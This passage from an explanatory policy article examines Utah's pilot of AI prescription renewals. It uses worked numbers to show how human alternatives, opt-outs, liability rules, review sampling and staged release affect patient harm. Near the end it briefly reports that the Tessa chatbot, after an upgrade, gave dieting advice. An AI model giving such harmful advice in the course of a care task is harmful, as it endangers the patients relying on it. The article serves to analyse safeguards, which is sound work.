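Missing information makes hidden mistakes more likely. Safe use of levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, depends on blood tests. In its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Utah considered whether to make access to patients' health records a condition of the pilot. In August, researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* noted that public materials still didn't show that the AI could access lab results or doctors' notes. They wrote, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does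 not see."

The American College of Physicians adds that a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening illness, and that agreement between the AI and its reviewers doesn't establish that the AI is safe on its own. The company replies that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. That seems fair, and someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets is in danger too. The AI should be compared with how busy clinics actually handle renewals. Utah doesn't have that comparison yet, and it has scheduled most measures of benefit for the pilot's later stages.

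### What deployers do with the reassurance

A human alternative can also make deployers less careful. A manager who knows that patients can always ask for a nurse may feel safe letting the AI do more, or having clinicians check less of its work. Suppose this raises the AI's error rate in the model from 2% to 3%. The AI now makes 30 errors, patients and staff correct 21.6% of them, and 23.5 people are harmed, compared with 20 when the clinic was careful and had no human alternative. If the error rate rises above about 2.6%, the human alternative no longer reduces harm overall.

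Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Doctronic's agreement lists the patient's right to ask for a physician among its safety protocols, so the company already counts it as a safeguard. But Utah made the AI's independence depend on reviewed cases, not on that right.

The pressure to expand is easier to document. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approval of one use tends to lead quickly to a much larger role than anyone had planned. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Utah announced further pilots in October, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. In November, the state still hadn't finished reviewing Doctronic's figures. But it also brought in outside evaluators, and WBAP's *Can AI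 Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that doctors must review every acne case.

### Who leaves, and what the clinic stops seeing

Some patients will use a human alternative more than others. If the model's 1,000 patients fall into two groups of 500, and 50% of those harmed in the first group notice the error but only 10% in the second do, the average is still 30% and the total harmed is still 15.7. But 6.4 of them are in the first group and 9.3 are in the second.

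The second group might include people who don't speak the clinic's language well, who have little medical knowledge, or who have learned that complaining gets them nowhere. Surveys have found that attitudes to AI in care differ by income and race, but they didn't measure who would catch an error. A clinic that reports only the average would miss the difference between the groups.

Opt-outs can also hide problems. Suppose an AI serves 1,000 patients and struggles to understand the accents of 100 of them. It makes serious errors with 11% of those 100 and 1% of the other 900, for a total of 20 errors, or 2%. Now suppose 80 of the 100 ask for a nurse the first time the AI garbles a question. The AI makes about 11 errors among the remaining 920 patients, so its measured error rate falls to 1.2%. The manager may think the software has improved, even though it understands accents no better than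 before.

A clinic should want patients to leave the AI when they have good reason to, but it has to count those who do. Staff can record why each patient asked for a person, and read abandoned conversations as well as completed ones. If a nurse corrects an AI error after a handover, the clinic should record it as an AI error. Under Doctronic's agreement, the share of patients who ask for a physician becomes a formal measure only from the second stage. That is late, because the figure could reveal problems in the first week.

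### Who is liable when a person steps in

When a patient asks for a person instead of AI, a clinician takes on the case and some of the legal risk. Richard Anderson, who heads the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, argues that if a doctor follows AI advice that departs from the standard of care and the result is bad, the doctor has by definition violated that standard. But Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

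A nurse or doctor who worries about this will be tempted to agree with the software, even though the patient asked for a person who might disagree with it. The pressure to agree could grow. Littrell reports that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said OpenAI's Sam Altman told him it would now be malpractice to diagnose or prescribe without at least checking AI. That isn't the law, and OpenAI sells the product. But Anderson expects AI to become the standard of care eventually, piece by piece. A doctor could then face too much legal risk to honor a request for care without any AI.

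Utah's agreement also gives Doctronic's clinicians an incentive to avoid talking to patients. The state's licensing division will not discipline a clinician for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, but only if that clinician has no direct contact with the patient or with other providers. Patients can still sue, and the company has malpractice insurance. But the company's terms of service deny that any physician-patient relationship exists, cap damages and require individual arbitration, according to a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*.

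In October, the American Medical Association proposed dividing responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems when clinical AI harms patients. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, notes that the proposal also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that can make an AI company's customer cover the company's legal costs. In November, the association went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients, according to Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*.

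The request for protection from liability is reasonable for a doctor who couldn't have known that the software was wrong, but much less so for one who approved its output without reading it. Broad protection would make careless approval less risky for doctors. Protecting doctors without making developers and deployers liable would also leave injured patients with nobody to claim compensation from. A better rule would hold the clinician who takes over responsible for her own assessment, and the deployer or developer responsible for what the AI did before then. Courts have hardly begun to deal with this question, which Mello says nobody has yet asked them to decide.

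### Safeguards that don't wait for the patient

Other safeguards can find errors that patients never notice, though each has gaps.

| Safeguard | What it does best | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human alternative | Corrects mistakes that the patient can recognize | Hidden errors, and patients who don't ask |
| Review before the decision takes effect | Stops an error before it reaches the patient | Hurried reviewers who trust the AI too much |
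| Review of a random sample | Finds patterns, including among patients who never complain | Usually too late for the patients in the sample |
| Staged release | Limits how many people an unsafe system can harm | Later changes to the software |

Reviewing a random 10% of the model's 1,000 cases would find about two of the 20 errors, while the human alternative corrects about four. But two errors may be enough to identify the cause, and fixing it would protect later patients. If the fix halved the AI's error rate, ten of the next 1,000 patients would avoid harm without having to notice an error themselves.

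A small pilot should set a minimum number of cases to review rather than a percentage, because a percentage can yield too few cases to catch serious errors. If 2% of cases contain a serious error that a reviewer would recognize, a sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. Doctronic received about 257 requests a month through September. Even if all of them had led to renewals, a monthly check of 5% to 10% would cover only 13 to 26 cases, with a 23% to 41% chance of including an error. In most months the reviewers would find no serious errors and might conclude that there were none.

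Staged release has a similar limit. If physicians checked 250 renewals and found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 cases with no serious errors, it could still be as high as 0.24%. This is a good argument for Utah's second stage, provided physicians review all 1,000 cases. Setting the pass mark in advance also helps. Utah's agreement with Legion requires more than 98% agreement in the first stage, which allows at most four disagreements in 250. Doctronic's agreement lists the same measure but includes no pass mark.

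The stages need to start again when the software changes substantially. Tessa had passed a randomized trial, but the upgraded version gave dieting advice.

The human alternative is still useful when physicians check the model's output, because patients know things that reviewers don't. Suppose a physician's check stops half of the model's 20 errors. If the human alternative still prevents harm from 21.6% of the rest, the number of patients harmed falls from ten to 7.8. The gain would be smaller if patients mostly noticed the same errors as physicians, and larger if they noticed different ones.

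Tomas's record may list a blood thinner that he stopped taking a month ago. Every reviewer who reads the record will see a sensible plan for a man on blood thinners, and only Tomas can tell them it's wrong. The hospital can check for this before he complains by having the voice agent read him the list of his medicines and put him through to a nurse if he says any of it is out of date.
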